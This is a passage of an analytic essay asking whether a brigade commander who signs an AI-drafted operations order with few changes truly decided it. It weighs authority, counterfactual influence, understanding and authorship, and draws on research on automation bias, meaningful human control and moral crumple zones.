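Philosophers have disputed for decades whether responsibility requires this kind of power. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man who acts for his own reasons, unaware that somebody else would have made him do the same thing if he had wavered. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. A commander who studied the draft, agreed with it, and finished at 0350 is in a similar position. She endorsed the order, and it is fair to hold her responsible for it, but by then the outcome hardly depended on her.

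The other part of the test is what she would do with a flawed draft. Her change to the limit of advance shows that she would correct a draft based on an old fuel figure when the logistics officer gives her a new one. It is weak evidence that she would have corrected flaws in the 97 commitments she left alone.

How much other people can rely on a commander's signature depends on how she treats flawed drafts. Suppose 5 drafts in 100 have a serious flaw, and a careful commander and a hurried one both approve 98 per cent of the sound drafts unchanged. The careful commander also approves 30 per cent of the flawed drafts unchanged, and the hurried commander approves 96 per cent of them. Their overall acceptance rates are similar, at about 95 and 98 per cent. But only 1.6 per cent of the drafts the careful commander approves are flawed, against 4.9 per cent for the hurried one, which is almost the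 same as the 5 per cent among all drafts. A battalion that receives the hurried commander's order can tell from her signature that she had the right to sign it, but learns almost nothing about whether the plan is sound.

### Reasons she can give on the radio

A commander needs to understand the reasons for a plan during the battle even more than at an inquiry afterwards. Suppose a battalion commander calls at 0930 to say that the northern road is blocked and asks whether he may use the southern one. If his superior knows that the plan avoided the southern road because its bridge can't carry tanks, she can send his trucks that way and hold back the tanks. If she knows only that the software ranked the northern road higher, she has to guess or start the staff work again.

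Repeating the reasons given in the draft isn't enough to show that the commander made the decision, because people are good at producing reasons for choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and people explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. It is better to ask the commander questions the draft doesn't answer: which course she rejected, what it would have done better, and what news would change her mind.

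Asking this about all 100 commitments would be unreasonable, because no brigade commander can explain every march time, and she has a staff so that she doesn't need to. She should be able to explain the main effort, the size of the reserve, the limit of advance and the risk she has accepted, which might be ten commitments in all. If the software made all ten and she can't defend them, she doesn't pass, even if she corrected the spelling in the other 90.

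The Pentagon's AI principles also require relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how developers built it. An officer with that understanding could still have no idea why a language model's plan sends the main attack north, and one who had worked out the plan herself could explain it without knowing anything about language models.

### Who framed the choice

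A commander passes most of the authorship test if she approved the criteria the afternoon before and named the axes she wanted the staff to examine, but fails most of it if the software supplied both the courses of action and the weights.

She may not be able to find out who set the weights. Some might come from the captain's prompt, and others from a default that an engineer at the vendor chose a year earlier for a different customer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that setting weights this way hides political and ethical choices from commanders and breaks the chain of accountability. How much weight to give casualties against speed is one such choice. A captain's matrix can hide it too, but she can usually ask the captain, who works in the same headquarters.

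Military doctrine may be moving the starting point further from the commander. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new text describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because a person monitoring an action that software began may have the authority, and perhaps the power, to stop it, even though she didn't frame it.

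The table applies the four tests to three ways of reaching the same signed order. The signed text is identical in all three and keeps 97 of the draft's 100 commitments.

| How the order came about | Authority | Difference | Understanding | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chose the axis, reserve and weights, the software wrote the order, and she corrected the line | Yes | Yes, at least on fuel | Yes | Yes |
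| The software proposed the plan, and she checked it against her own notes and corrected the line | Yes | Yes, at least on fuel | Mostly | Partly |
| The software proposed the plan, the logistics officer corrected the line, and she signed after four minutes | Yes | The staff passes, but she doesn't | No | No |

The brigade at Fort Polk that planned at the map and used AI to write up the result belongs in the top row, even though software wrote nearly every sentence of its first draft. A case can therefore have a high survival share whether it passes all four tests or only one.

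### Meaningful human control

Many people who want to restrict autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", which is meant to require more than a human somewhere in the process. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do, and accepts responsibility for its effects.

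For the brigade's order, tracking means the plan would have changed if the fuel had run lower or if refugees had filled the northern road. This resembles the difference test, except that it applies to the software, staff and commander together. In the bottom row of the table, the order did track the fuel, because the logistics officer corrected it. A program connected to live fuel reports could have tracked it without human involvement. Tracing doesn't require the commander to understand the system either, since the person who does could be the plans captain or an engineer who has never met the commander.

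On this account, humans can have meaningful control over an order even if the commander decides very little of it. That may be good enough for a missile, but it is less satisfactory for an order, because battalions fall back on the commander's intent when the plan fails, and they can do this much better if she had a clear intent of her own.

Governments haven't agreed on any such standard even for weapons. Fakti, citing the Washington Post, reports that in September American and Russian diplomats removed a provision from the draft UN text that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. In November the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal status is undecided, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding one.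 Because the talks are about autonomous weapons, the instrument probably wouldn't cover AI-drafted orders.

### Reassurance and blame

Ben Green's argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives reason to distrust the commander's signature even as a safeguard. He examined 41 policies that require a person to check an algorithm's output and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. In his view, the requirement does harm by reassuring the public and letting agencies adopt faulty software without fixing it. He wants institutions to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. Under that standard, a headquarters would have to measure how many planted errors its commander catches before counting her approval as protection.

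Green wrote about civilian government, where a caseworker may get an hour's training and a quota. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with him that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces might govern AI better than companies do, because they can test equipment, write doctrine and train the people who use it far more strictly. They disagree about whether an institution can make human review work by trying harder. Armed forces have more control over their people, but training has a poor record against automation bias, so Green's demand for proof beforehand seems reasonable for an army too.

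Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which much of the blame fell on operators who had only limited control over an automated system. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The commander in the bottom row of the table could easily be blamed in the same way, because she had authority over the decision but little real control.

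An officer might reply that this is how command is supposed to work. Navies hold a ship's captain responsible for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, because the rule gives captains a reason to train the watch properly. The reply has force, but it depends on the captain's power to train the officer on the bridge, set standing orders and relieve him if he is careless. A brigade commander can't retrain a vendor's model, and she may not learn that the vendor has changed it. She can refuse to use it, limit it to certain annexes or insist on checks, and it is fair to hold her responsible for those choices. If higher headquarters requires the tool and sets a deadline that leaves no time for checks, much of the responsibility belongs to that headquarters.

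### "Commanders have always signed what others wrote"

Many commanders have signed a human staff's order with 97 of its 100 commitments unchanged, and nobody said that the operations officer had really decided. The same survival share alone therefore can't disqualify a commander who signs an AI draft. Some of the commanders who signed human drafts would also have failed the understanding test, or signed after four minutes. It is unfair to hold AI drafts to a standard that no human staff ever met.

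But commanders may have had good reason to sign those orders with so little checking, because a human staff provides things that a draft alone may not.

One difference is shared intent. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the result will affect them personally. An officer who saw the commander hesitate about a river crossing can plan for her doubt even if she never wrote it down. Software can plan only from the information it is given. A headquarters can narrow this gap by recording and transcribing the discussion at the map, as the brigade at Fort Polk did. Wilcox and Metcalf think that the emotional bond between commanders and their troops will never transfer to a machine. They may be right, but they don't test how much worse the orders would be without it.

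Dissent is less clearly an advantage of human staffs. A captain who tells a colonel that her plan won't work takes a risk, which gives the colonel reason to listen, but the same risk keeps many captains quiet. Software faces no such risk and will criticise a plan whenever somebody asks it to. But somebody has to ask, and an objection made without risk or effort is easier to ignore, especially if the program raised twenty others that morning.

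Human staffs are also answerable for their work. An engineer who makes up a bridge rating knows that the commander will remember it. A model can generate an explanation on request, but nobody vouches for it unless an officer has checked it. In practice, the plans captain who ran the software will have to answer for its errors. If he had two hours to check 16,000 words, the blame will fall on a junior officer who had little chance of catching them.

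The last difference is in how mistakes combine. Suppose a division has four brigades, and each brigade's plan has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly treating a river as fordable. If four human staffs err independently, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one gets it wrong, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. If one program drafts all four plans and makes the same mistake in each, there is a 90 per cent chance that no plan is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all four are. The average number of wrong plans is 0.4 in both cases. The division with the shared program avoids the mistake more often, but when the mistake happens, no brigade gets across the river to help the others.

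Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture" and warn that shared models miss the same surprises. Real staffs aren't fully independent either, since their officers attended the same schools and read the same enemy reports, so the gap is smaller than in the example. The White House's plan to bring in models from several vendors could narrow it further, unless all the models are given the same outdated report.

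Staff work also trains commanders. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that a commander's judgement grows through repeated practice, and a captain who has written thirty orders has had plenty of it. If software writes those orders instead, the captain may reach command in ten years much less able to recognise a bad one. Nobody can have measured this yet. If it happens, it will weaken the human check on the drafts just as armies come to depend on them.

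The commander of a human staff could be called the decider partly because of the work her staff had done. She could safely change little because several people who knew her mind, and who had to live with the result, had already argued over the plan. She can still reasonably be called the decider if officers like these argue over an AI draft before it reaches her, but it is hard to see what justifies the same trust when the draft comes from one captain and a program.

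### When the draft is good

Approving a draft almost unchanged doesn't count against a commander if the draft was good. Changing a sound plan to prove that she is in charge would be vanity, and reviewers in experiments often made good plans worse.

Kahn gives the example of a catapult launching an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps his hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than he can. The Navy's flight manual tells him to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely, but he is still responsible for the aircraft.

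The Navy can ask this of its pilots because every catapult launch is the same short manoeuvre, and a long record shows how the computer performs. A brigade attack happens once, against an enemy trying to make the plan fail. Some parts of an order resemble the launch. Converting a finished route into a march table is routine arithmetic, so a headquarters could test a program on hundreds of old examples and then stop second-guessing it, but there is no such record for testing a program's choice of main effort.

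A commander who reads a good draft closely and changes nothing has done the same job as a pilot who watches a launch. But nobody could tell from the signed order alone whether she had read the draft or never opened the file.
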